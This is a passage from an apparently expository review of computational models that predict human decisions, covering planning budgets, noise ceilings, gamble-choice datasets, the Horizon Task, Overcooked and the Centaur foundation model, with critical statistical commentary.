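The second addition shows how closely the value function and the search depend on each other, because it fixed a fault in how the planner discarded moves by adding a new weight to the value function.

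Kuperwajs and colleagues apparently looked for faults in the same games they used for scoring. They count about 2.7 million positions where the planner's predicted move differed from the person's, almost exactly the number it got wrong in the test set. Reusing the games can hardly have inflated the results with over four million test moves and only a few new parameters, but it could have in a study of 40 people.

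### Replacing temperature with planning effort

In a softmax model, the chance of an error depends only on how much worse the other options are. But some good moves are harder to find than others. Suppose the best move is better by the same amount in two chess positions, but the advantage is obvious in one and appears only after five moves in the other. Softmax predicts the same error rate in both.

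Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the temperature with a distribution over how much a person plans. The probability that person $i$ takes action $a$ is

$$P_i(a\mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi(a\mid s; R, b)$$

Here $b$ is the budget, or number of planning steps, and $\pi$ gives the choice probabilities of someone with reward $R$ who plans for exactly $b$ steps. The modeler estimates how often each person, or group of similar people, uses each budget. Suppose a chess player searches deeply enough to see the best move's hidden advantage on 40% of turns. She plays that move 95% of the time when she sees the advantage, but only 20% of the time when she doesn't, because another move looks better. Overall she plays it on 50% of turns ($0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.2$), compared with 95% when the advantage is obvious.

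The method is practical for any planning procedure that improves its answer step by step, because running the procedure once to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. In the maze, simulated agents looked 1 to 20 steps ahead for an exit. In the color game, one person saw three colors and described one of them so that a partner could pick it out. A literal speaker uses any word that fits. A speaker who plans further also considers how the partner will interpret the word, and might call a purplish patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. In chess, the budget was the number of positions examined in a Monte Carlo tree search, which extends promising lines of play one position at a time.

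| Held-out prediction | Budgets estimated by | Rival model | Rival accuracy | Budget model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: next move (simulated) | Agent | Softmax | 20% | 44% |
| Colors: speaker's target | Pair's skill | Softmax | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colors: speaker's target | Difficulty | Softmax | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Colors: listener's choice | Pair's skill | Softmax | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Colors: listener's choice | Difficulty | Softmax | 82.7% | 82.1% |
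| Chess: next move | Player's rating | Search with varying reliance on habit | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess: next move | Opponent's rating | Search with varying reliance on habit | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess: next move | Time control | Search with varying reliance on habit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The budget model has a large advantage over softmax only in the maze, where the agents followed the budget model exactly. On human data, it did better than softmax in two of the four color comparisons and worse in the other two. The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, or about 38 of roughly 4,700 test rounds, so the color game gives no clear reason to prefer either model.

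The chess results don't involve softmax temperature. Both models search, but the budget model varies the amount of search, while its rival varies how strongly the search favors the moves people usually play in such positions. The budget model won all three comparisons by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. A gain of 0.4 points is a net 48 of 12,040 test moves, and Jacob and colleagues give no standard errors. The three comparisons also use the same moves, so winning all three is weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

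The evidence that search helps predict human moves at all is better in chess. A network that imitates human moves predicted 42.06% of them correctly without search and 43.64% with a fixed search of 100 positions. As in four-in-a-row, the value function came from data. Jacob and colleagues trained it on about six million moves from human games.

Other information about the player may matter more than the budget. In *Otter* (2026), a neural network for predicting human chess moves gained 5.24 percentage points in accuracy when given the last 20 moves as well as the current position. Including the game format and time pressure added another 2.38 points. The best move rarely depends on how the position arose, so the earlier moves probably help by revealing the player's plans and habits.

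The budget model's main advantage is that its parameters are easier to interpret. In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the maze, the fitted softmax temperatures did not differ between agents that looked 1 step ahead and those that looked 20.

### When different people plan differently

In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) studied a task in which people clicked to gather information before acting, so the clicks recorded much of their planning. The share of trials on which people used the best strategy rose from under 1% to 29% over 120 trials. He and Lieder modeled this improvement as people learning by trial and error which clicks were worthwhile.

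He and Lieder considered three additions to the basic learner: an internal reward for finding useful information, a personal cost or enjoyment of mental effort, and an explicit estimate of what stopping now would earn. The rules of the task don't determine how much a person dislikes or enjoys mental effort, so even here part of the reward has to be inferred from the data. They compared the eight possible combinations of these additions for each person by BIC.

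The best BIC came from one of the seven extended models for 244 people and from the basic learner for 102. These counts may overstate how common the additions are, because there were seven extended models and only one basic learner. BIC is also less reliable than usual here, because each model has at least 66 parameters per person, mostly the person's initial feature weights, and each person made only around 300 clicks and decisions to stop.

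He and Lieder also compared the four models that include each addition with the four that don't, which gives both sides an equal number of chances. Simply adding up everyone's scores would assume that a single model is right for everybody, and one unusual person could then decide the result. If 99 people favor model A by 1 nat each and one favors model B by 150, B wins by 51. Random-effects model selection instead supposes that each person follows model $k$ with an unknown probability $r_k$, and infers these proportions from the individual scores. The exceedance probability is the probability that one model is more common than all the others:

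$$P(r_k > r_j \text{ for every other } j \mid \text{data})$$

The exceedance probability measures confidence that a model is the most common one, not how common it is. Suppose 7 of 10 people clearly follow model A and the other 3 clearly follow model B. If every proportion was equally plausible beforehand, the exceedance probability for A is 89%. With 70 of 100 people following A, it is over 99.9%, although the share is the same.

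| Addition | Estimated share of people | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for useful information | 30% | 0% |
| Personal value of effort | 35% | 0% |
| Estimating the value of stopping | 9% | 0% |

An exceedance probability of zero means that people whose behavior is better explained by adding mental effort to the model are almost certainly a minority, though they still make up an estimated third or so of the population.

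All eight models failed a predictive check. When He and Lieder simulated learners with the fitted parameters, the simulated learners discovered the best strategy more slowly than people did. None of the extended models came significantly closer to the human rate than the basic learner, even when He and Lieder compared each one only with the people it fitted best. The BIC comparison identifies the best available model of each person's clicks, but all eight miss something about how people learn.

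### Inferring what people ignored

People can also simplify a problem by leaving things out of it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as if the others did not exist. She is more likely to attend to a set of objects if it leads to a better plan, and less likely if the set is large. She may also have biases, such as a habit of ignoring ice. The modeler can't observe which set $C$ she attends to, so the probability of her trip averages over the possibilities:

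$$P(\text{trip}) = \sum_C P(C)\prod_t \pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)$$

In one example, ice can make the car slide sideways into a parked car. A driver with a strong bias to ignore ice drives straight over two patches of it. A model that assumes full attention has to explain this route through the reward, for instance with a very small penalty for hitting a parked car.

Banerjee and colleagues treat the reward as known and infer only the biases. They tested their method on simulated drivers. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) also used simulation, with a planner whose memory fades, so neither study shows that such models predict people better than softmax. With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trips from each, Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered biases about traffic cones better than biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a cone is small, so whether a driver attends to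 cones depends largely on her bias. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that she attends to parked cars whatever her bias, which makes that bias hard to infer from her behavior.

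## Gambles and slot machines: how predictable people are at best

Neural networks trained on board games predict people's moves better than planning models do, but a larger network or more data might predict them better still. A more direct way to find the limit on how well people's choices can be predicted is to give a person the same choice twice. If she chooses differently the second time, no model given only the problem could have predicted both choices with certainty. Researchers call the best score such a model could reach the noise ceiling.

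### What two repeats can show

Suppose a person takes the riskier of two gambles with probability $p$ whenever she sees that pair, and her earlier choice doesn't influence her later one. She takes it both times with probability $p^2$ and refuses it both times with probability $(1-p)^2$, so her two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a model's only input is the gambles, the best it can do on this problem is to use the true value of $p$. It would then predict the more likely choice, with an average loss of $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

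It is tempting to work backward from a measured agreement rate to the ceiling. But people can be equally consistent overall in different ways, as these two invented people show:

| | Favors one option with probability 0.854 on every problem | Certain on half the problems, tosses a coin on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeats agree | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Best possible loss per choice | 0.42 nats | 0.35 nats |
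| Best possible mean squared error | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Four repeats split two against two | 9% | 19% |

The coin-tosser is harder to predict as measured by accuracy but easier as measured by log score, because a model can correctly assign probability 1 to half of her choices and incurs no log loss on them.

These two people are the extremes. For any mix of problems that produces 75% agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%, and the best possible loss is between 0.35 and 0.42 nats. Agreement does determine the best possible mean squared error exactly, because that error is the average of $p(1-p)$, or half the rate of disagreement. A third repeat adds no information, because three choices all agree with probability $1-3p(1-p)$, which averages 62.5% for both people, but a fourth can tell them apart.

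Some laboratory studies of gambles have far more repeats than this. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) analyzes a public dataset in which 686 people in Israel each faced 20 to 28 pairs of gambles and made 517 decisions on average. Roughly 20 decisions per pair are enough to estimate a person's $p$ on each pair with a standard error of about 0.1. However, people in such experiments often see payoffs between repeats, so some of their changes of mind may be learning rather than noise.

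### Completeness

A ceiling makes it possible to say how much of the predictable part of behavior a model captures. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as

$$\frac{\text{naive error}-\text{model error}}{\text{naive error}-\text{best possible error}}$$

A lookup table estimates the lowest possible error by predicting, for each problem, the average answer to the same problem in other data. In one application, 179 students in Zurich stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries, giving 8,906 answers in total. The naive prediction for each lottery was its average payoff.

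| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility replaces each payoff with its subjective value. Cumulative prospect theory also treats losses differently from gains and allows for people misjudging probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory removes only 35% of the naive error, but that is $36.43/38.23$, or 95%, of what the lookup table removes. A better formula based on the same payoffs and probabilities could therefore hardly improve the predictions. Larger improvements would require new information, such as how the same person valued other lotteries.

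The lookup table needs many answers to each problem. Here it had about 160 per lottery, so errors in its averages hardly matter. With only 15, its prediction error would rise to about 69.5, and cumulative prospect theory would appear 106% complete.

Completeness can also change a comparison between datasets. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games with three possible actions. The model was about two-thirds complete in two sets of games, although it mispredicted 49% of choices in the first and 44% in the second. The lookup table's error was also higher in the first set, at 41% compared with 34%.

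A model can also score high because it is flexible. One that could reproduce any lookup table would be 100% complete whatever people did. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits invented data that people might have produced. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead averages a theory's error over a distribution of parameter values, so a theory that allows many badly fitting values scores lower, as it would under the marginal likelihood.

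### Nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected online choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. Their simplest models are reward models for a one-step problem, which use a softmax to turn the values of the two gambles into choice probabilities. Neural networks learned the utility function, which gives the reward from each payoff, so the researchers didn't have to assume a formula for it. The table shows how often each model predicted the gamble that most participants chose.

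| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, which adds distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility functions and two distortions | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network is a direct behavior model, so it doesn't have to give each gamble its own value. It outperforms expected utility by 3.4 percentage points, which suggests that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative. A fixed reward for each payoff cannot represent that dependence. The mixture model, whose utility function depends on the pair of gambles, recovers about four-fifths of the network's advantage.

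Later work has made the simpler theories more compact but has not closed the gap. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) ran an automated search for formulas on these data and found one that agrees with the majority choice on 82.4% of problems, about the same as Peterson and colleagues' prospect theory.

Peterson and colleagues describe the unconstrained network's performance as a lower bound on the best possible. Their results show why, since on small samples the flexible networks did worse than theories devised by people, and overtook those theories only as the data grew. A researcher with a few hundred problems would have concluded that people were less predictable than they are.

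The upper limit is also uncertain, because the majority in a small sample can be wrong. In the data collection described in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), an average of 16 people answered each problem, making five choices each. Suppose that 60% of choices on a problem would favor gamble A in the long run. In a sample of 15 people, the majority of choices would favor A 79% of the time if everyone always repeated their first choice, and 96% of the time if all 75 choices were independent. Even a perfect model could not predict the sample majority more often than that on such problems. Whether 84.81% is close to the upper limit therefore depends on how consistent individuals are and how many of the problems divide choices almost evenly.

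The ceiling also depends on who is choosing and where. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the online choices with laboratory choices. In some problems, one gamble was clearly better because it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. For 95% of these problems, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time in the laboratory, but between 62% and 97% of the time online.

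Thomas and colleagues could explain much of this difference with two noise parameters. They took a network trained on the laboratory data, assumed that 27.6% of online participants were guessing, and multiplied everyone else's log odds by 0.62. If 90% of people choose a gamble in the laboratory, the adjusted network predicts that 72% will choose it online. These changes reduced the squared error on held-out online problems from 0.028 to 0.015, compared with 0.010 for a similar network trained on the online data.

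Multiplying the log odds by 0.62 is the same as raising the softmax temperature by 60%. A modeler who fixed the temperature in advance would conclude that online participants cared less about money.

### Repeating a game without telling the player

People choosing between gambles are told the payoffs and probabilities, but in many decisions they have to learn them. Researchers study this learning with the Horizon Task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. She makes her first four plays as instructed, so the researchers control what she knows about each machine. She then makes either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful in the six-choice games, where she can use what she learns in later choices.

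The standard model describes the first free choice by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})}=\frac{\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference between the average payoffs she has seen from the two machines, and $\Delta I$ records which machine she has seen less often. The weight $A$ is a reward for gaining information, $b$ is a preference for one side, and $\sigma$ is the temperature. The fitted temperature is higher in long games. Psychologists call this random exploration and suggest that people deliberately choose more erratically when there is more to gain from exploring.

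*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) tested whether this behavior is random by secretly repeating games. Sixty-five people played an average of 65 pairs of games each. The two games in a pair had the same instructed plays and payoffs and were several minutes apart. If chance alone explained people's departures from the model, the choices in a pair would agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, calculated separately for each payoff difference and amount of information. They agreed more often than this, though far from always. Something about the payoffs that the model leaves out, perhaps their order, must have influenced people the same way both times.

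Wang and Wilson then split the noise into a part that stays the same when a game repeats and a part that changes. The repeating part accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. But in simulations their method underestimated that part's standard deviation by about 32%, and a rough correction raises its share of the variance to 26%. Even then, a model that captured all of the repeating part would lower the temperature by only about 14%.

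In a predictive check, simulations with both kinds of noise reproduced how often people contradicted themselves and how that rate changed with the length of the game. Models with only one kind of noise did not reproduce all the patterns.

The other 74–86% of the variance is an upper limit on randomness, because it also includes the effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where the person was looking or what had happened in earlier games.

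Both kinds of noise grew by a similar proportion in long games. Wang and Wilson point out that the same pattern would appear if the noise stayed constant but people gave less weight to the payoffs they had seen. People's choices fit both explanations equally well, for the same reason that reward size and temperature can't both be estimated. If people were giving less weight to payoffs, the name "random exploration" would be misleading, since the randomness would not have changed.

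### Can neural networks find the missing structure?

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden structure with flexible models instead of repeats. They combined earlier Horizon Task studies, with 1,392 people and 169,376 games, and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. They measured fit by pseudo-$R^2$, the proportion by which a model reduces the loss of a constant prediction:

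$$1-\frac{\text{loss of the model}}{\text{loss of the constant prediction}}$$

On held-out games, the standard model reduced the loss by 22% relative to guessing, and networks given the player's identity reduced it by 31% to 39%. The loss per choice was 0.69 nats for guessing, 0.54 for the standard model and 0.43 for the best network. The standard model therefore achieved 56% of the best network's improvement over guessing. Its true completeness, meaning its share of the best achievable improvement, could be lower because a better predictor might exist.

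The gains in accuracy were much smaller:

| Model | Short games | Long games | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks, player unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Standard model, separate parameters for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks, player known | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Networks with information from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

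When neither model uses information about the individual player, the networks are no more accurate overall than a formula with three parameters for each game length. Adding that information makes the networks more accurate, but they beat the individually fitted standard model by only about two points. Their advantage in log score is larger, and some of it may come from better calibration. Fitting the standard model to each person separately made it slightly less accurate in short games, a sign of overfitting, which also tends to make predictions overconfident.

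Luo and colleagues were mainly interested in the gap between short and long games. If people in long games follow rules that the standard model misses and treats as noise, flexible networks should improve predictions most on those games. Networks given the player's identity improved predictions by 2.0 points on short games and 2.2 on long ones, so the gap hardly changed.

Luo and colleagues' tests of several other explanations were weaker. The gap was 7.5 points even in people's first game, so practice doesn't seem to have caused it. But if they held out a tenth of these games, as in their other analyses, the test set had only about 140 games and the gap's standard error was about 7 points. The networks given information from earlier games received only the instructed plays, not the player's free choices, so they couldn't detect a habit of repeating or alternating choices. Their smaller gap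 also came from doing worse on short games, not better on long ones.

Within long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, which fits the idea that people explore less when they have less time to use what they learn. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game. However, the network predicted all six choices without seeing what the person had done, so by the last choice it lacked information that the player had.

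The results make it unlikely that the higher temperature in long games is just a product of the standard model's simple formula. They don't show that the remaining variation is random, and despite their title, Luo and colleagues accept that unmeasured influences such as gaze, fidgeting or boredom could explain it. A computer's "random" numbers follow a fixed rule, yet a network trained on them might predict them no better than chance. A flexible model's accuracy therefore shows the minimum amount of behavior that is predictable, and its failure to predict the rest is only weak evidence that the rest is random. The same applies to *Centaur* (2024), which learned from more than ten million choices in 160 experiments.

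A neural network gives a minimum for how well the visible features of a problem can predict choices, and repeated problems can give a maximum. If the two are close, a better model of those features could explain little more. The fitted temperature reflects everything the model does not explain, so adding a feature can lower it even though the person has not become more consistent.

### Why estimated ceilings can be wrong

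The estimated maximum is reliable only if repeats are independent and otherwise alike. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives the biases of several common estimators for brain recordings, where models are scored by correlation. Similar problems affect estimates based on choices.

People look less predictable than they are if they change between repeats of the same choice. Suppose someone takes a risky gamble 90% of the time when fresh and 60% of the time when tired, and she is always fresh the first time she sees it and tired the second. Her two choices agree 58% of the time, which implies that the best possible squared error is 0.21. But a model that always predicts 75% would have an error of 0.19, and a model given her state each time could reach 0.165. Maier and colleagues suggest that underestimating how predictable responses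 are may explain why models of brain activity often score above one commonly used ceiling.

Anything that carries over from one repeat to the next has the opposite effect. If a person accepts a gamble 70% of the time, their choices on two independent repeats will match 58% of the time. If they remember their earlier answer on 40% of repeats and give it again, agreement rises to 75%. A researcher relying on the higher figure would overestimate how well a model could predict a fresh choice from the gamble alone. Wang and Wilson separated their repeated games by several minutes to make them harder to recognize.

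Treating the correlation between two noisy repeats as the ceiling is also a mistake, because it sets the ceiling too low. A perfect model's predictions have no noise, so their correlation with a single repeat is the square root of the correlation between repeats. If repeats correlate at 0.5, a perfect model would reach 0.71.

The ceiling on predictive accuracy also depends on whether the model knows who is choosing. Suppose half the population always takes the safe gamble and the other half always takes the risky one. A model that doesn't know who is choosing can do no better than chance, while one that does can be right every time. A lookup table that pools everyone measures the lower ceiling, so a model fitted to individuals could legitimately beat it.

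Researchers can bound a between-person ceiling by predicting each person's answers from the group average. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, where 12 people judged how different two faces looked in each set. Including the person's own answers in the average makes the ceiling too high, and leaving them out makes it too low. With 12 people, including them would understate the best possible squared error by 8%, and leaving them out would overstate it by 9%.

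Guo and colleagues also found that six models predicted judgments of randomly chosen, front-facing artificial faces about equally well. The models' accuracy differed clearly when the researchers picked faces on which the models disagreed. Similarly, two reward models could come close to the ceiling on ordinary choices and still make different predictions in situations the data rarely include.

### Few natural decisions repeat exactly

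In most recordings of natural behavior, such as those from the German highways, the same situation rarely occurs twice. Even a commuter who faces the same junction every morning meets different traffic and remembers yesterday's route. If she turns the same way each time, she may have a stable preference or a habit, and her consistency would overstate how predictable she is on a new trip.

Modelers can instead group similar situations, but broad groups make the driver's sensible responses to different traffic look inconsistent, which makes the ceiling too low, and narrow groups each contain too few decisions. Fudenberg and colleagues recommend methods that assume similar situations lead to similar behavior, but the result then depends on what the modeler counts as similar. For natural demonstrations, the best available benchmark is therefore usually a flexible model that predicts behavior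 directly, and its score is only a lower bound on how predictable the behavior is.

### When one group is easier to predict

Without knowing the best score any model could reach, readers can easily credit a model for accuracy that comes from people being predictable. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 23 students who inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned 10 points but could burst the balloon, and a burst wiped out all the points earned on that balloon. The best policy was to stop after about 64 pumps. Liu and colleagues divided the students into a risk-prone group, who averaged 39 pumps, and a risk-averse group, who averaged 18, and fitted a reward function to each group.

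The test log-likelihood was −0.89 for the risk-prone group and −1.4 for the risk-averse group. Liu and colleagues concluded that risk-prone people are easier to predict and suggested that the model's reward functions represent them especially well. The scores don't support the second claim, because Liu and colleagues don't report the best possible score for either group or compare the model with a rival. If the best possible scores were −0.5 and −1.38, for example, the model would be nearly perfect for the risk-averse group and leave much more unexplained in the risk-prone group.

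Even the first conclusion depends on the score's unit, which is unclear. A model without rewards could give each group a constant chance of stopping, set to match the group's average number of pumps. If we ignore bursts, this model would score about −0.12 per decision for the risk-prone group and −0.20 for the risk-averse group, because people who pump more make more decisions that are easy to predict. Per balloon, the order reverses, with scores of about −4.7 and −3.9 respectively.

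If Liu and colleagues' scores are per decision, their model does worse than a coin toss, which scores −0.69. If they are per balloon, the model gives a typical risk-prone student's entire sequence of pumps a probability of 41%, which would be remarkably good for about 40 decisions.

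## A cooking game and general models of behavior: does a reward help prediction?

Assuming that people pursue a reward has helped prediction in some tasks and hurt it in others. A reward model predicted taxi routes better than Markov models did, but in four-in-a-row a planner predicted people's moves less well than a neural network trained only to predict them. The cooking game Overcooked allows a more direct comparison, because its rules fix the reward and researchers have recorded enough play to train a model to predict behavior without assuming a reward.

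### People who repeat their mistakes

In Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen and score by cooking and delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that softmax choice is a poor model for such games because it treats each departure from the best action as an independent random error. In their example, a commuter can walk to work by three routes, and route B is the best. If she takes route A four days in a row, a softmax model with a fixed reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

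Laidlaw and Dragan suppose instead that each person draws a whole policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation, and then keeps to it. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives a policy $\pi$ the probability

$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,\exp\{J(\pi)/\sigma\}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, $\sigma$ is the temperature, and $P_0(\pi)$ is how common the policy would be if rewards didn't matter. Policies that earn more are more likely, but a person may draw a flawed one and repeat the same mistake all game. Her actions are evidence about which policy she drew, so the model reweights the policies by how well they predicted her actions so far, then averages their predictions for the next one.

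For example, suppose a player keeps having to walk around a counter, and left and right are equally quick. Softmax gives each direction 50% every time. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a $P_0$ that favors people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. With their setting, a player who has gone right $k$ times out of $n$ will go right again with probability

$$\frac{k+0.2}{n+0.4}$$

which is 86% after one pass to the right and 92% after two. If she goes right ten times in a row, this model scores −1.18 nats in total and softmax scores −6.93. The adaptation backfires for a player who really does choose at random. After her first pass, it lowers the expected score for the second from −0.69 to −1.05.

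A kitchen has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the situation and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of random numbers produces a different policy, and the training favored policies that earned high rewards and differed from one another. They then simulated 50,000 of these policies playing the game and trained a second network to predict each action from the earlier ones. They trained neither network on human play, but they did use human data to check design choices such as how many random numbers to use.

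### Prediction with and without the reward

The human data came from pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts for about three minutes per game. The direct model used behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict people's actions from the current situation. All the models predicted the same test games, one action at a time.

| Model | Uses the reward | Human data used | Held-out prediction |
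|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | Yes | None | No better than guessing |
| Softmax choice | Yes | None | No better than guessing |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Yes | The player's earlier actions in the same game | Nearly as good as behavior cloning |
| Behavior cloning | No | A separate set of recorded games | Best of the four |

Guessing uniformly among the game's six actions scores −1.79 nats per action. This is easy to beat because the most common action by far was "stay", which does nothing. A game has about 1,200 steps of about 0.15 seconds each, which is less time than most people need to react. If people stayed on 60% of steps and divided the rest evenly among the other five actions, a model that always predicted those frequencies would score −1.32. A player who maximizes reward has little reason to pause, so the softmax model does badly largely because it fails to predict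 pauses. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the stay actions, softmax did better, but the policy distribution and behavior cloning still predicted better than it did.

The choice of temperature may also have hurt the softmax model's predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan used the highest temperature at which simulated players still earned a reasonable reward, rather than fitting it to people's play. Fitting it could have kept the model from doing worse than guessing and might have improved its predictions.

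To test what the reward contributed, Laidlaw and Dragan kept the adaptation but removed the reward, drawing policies from $P_0$ alone. This version seemed to match behavior cloning, mainly because it learned during each game that people usually stay. It predicted poorly when stay actions were excluded, so including the reward helped predict what people did when they moved. Another version, which trained a behavior-cloning network from scratch during each test game, generally did worse than both leading models.

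The near tie between the two leading models is harder to interpret because the policy distribution adapts to the player's earlier actions, while behavior cloning uses only the current situation. A direct model trained on the recorded games might have predicted clearly better if it had also used the player's earlier actions. The result does show that a known reward, a simulator and a few minutes of one person's play can largely replace a collection of recorded games.

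### Centaur: one direct model for many tasks

Centaur is a direct behavior model on a much larger scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning Llama, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. Psych-101, the training data, describes in plain text 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuning kept the original parameters fixed and added new ones, 0.15% of the total, to better predict people's responses.

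Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the average loss per response, so lower is better.

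| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-stage choice task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, Centaur gave people's actual choices about 13% more probability on average than the cognitive models did, and it predicted better in all but one experiment. But the cognitive models were at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. Centaur, by contrast, receives each participant's session so far and can adapt to their habits, much as the Boltzmann policy distribution does. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person and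 test them on that person's other choices. A fairer comparison would start the cognitive models from the range of parameters found in the training participants and update them for each new participant during the session.

The slot machine result is more of a challenge to reward models, since predicting behavior in new tasks is supposed to be their strength. The cognitive model took its parameters from the two-option Horizon Task and scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. Centaur was also trained on the Horizon Task, and on other experiments with more than three options. Centaur may have transferred better because it learned from a wider range of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that direct models transfer better in general.

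The logical reasoning score is hard to judge without knowing how many answers people could choose from. The items came from the Law School Admission Test, whose standard questions have five options, and guessing uniformly among five gives a loss of 1.61 nats. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama here, but the predictions still may not have been good.

### Does Centaur use the task?

A model can score well on many experiments by predicting that people will repeat their previous choice. Suppose a person plays two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that gives every repetition a probability of 0.99 has an average log-likelihood of −0.06 per choice from the second choice on, compared with −0.69 for guessing. This model ignores the payoffs, and the only choice it predicts badly is the switch, which the experiment was designed to study.

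Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such dependencies between choices. They found that Centaur could outperform the cognitive models even without a task description, but did worse than those models on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history. Liu and Ding ran a similar test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four without the instructions, and on two when given only the choices.

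The weakness of the comparison models partly explains these results. A model that uses only the choice history can learn that a particular participant favors one key, which a cognitive model with the same parameters for everyone can't do. A model that does use the task information can also beat such a cognitive model. Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than in any of Liu and Ding's altered conditions, so it used at least some of what they removed.

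Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always press J, and Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. They take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't follow instructions. But the recorded participants never received that order, and their earlier choices included other keys. A good predictor of their behavior should disregard an instruction they evidently weren't following.

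Ordinary held-out scoring doesn't settle the dispute. Ding told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that overfitting can go undetected when the training and test data contain the same shortcuts. Centaur's test participants did the same experiments as its training participants, so any habits the two groups shared would improve its score.

Simulated behavior is a stronger test, because a model that only repeats earlier choices will get stuck. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on the Horizon Task with its own choices fed back in. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar preference for the less familiar machine. Their equivalence test allowed a difference of 3 points either way, about one standard deviation of people's scores.

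Namazova and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the same task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a simple learning model, but its simulated choices didn't show the human difference between short and long games, and its share of good choices didn't rise over a long game as people's does. Both conclusions can be true, because average earnings can match even when the pattern of choices over time does not. In a task where the better machine changed halfway through, some simulated runs never switched. These runs were compared with another model instead of people, but a run that never responds to 50 rounds of poor payoffs is clearly a failure. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model both predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

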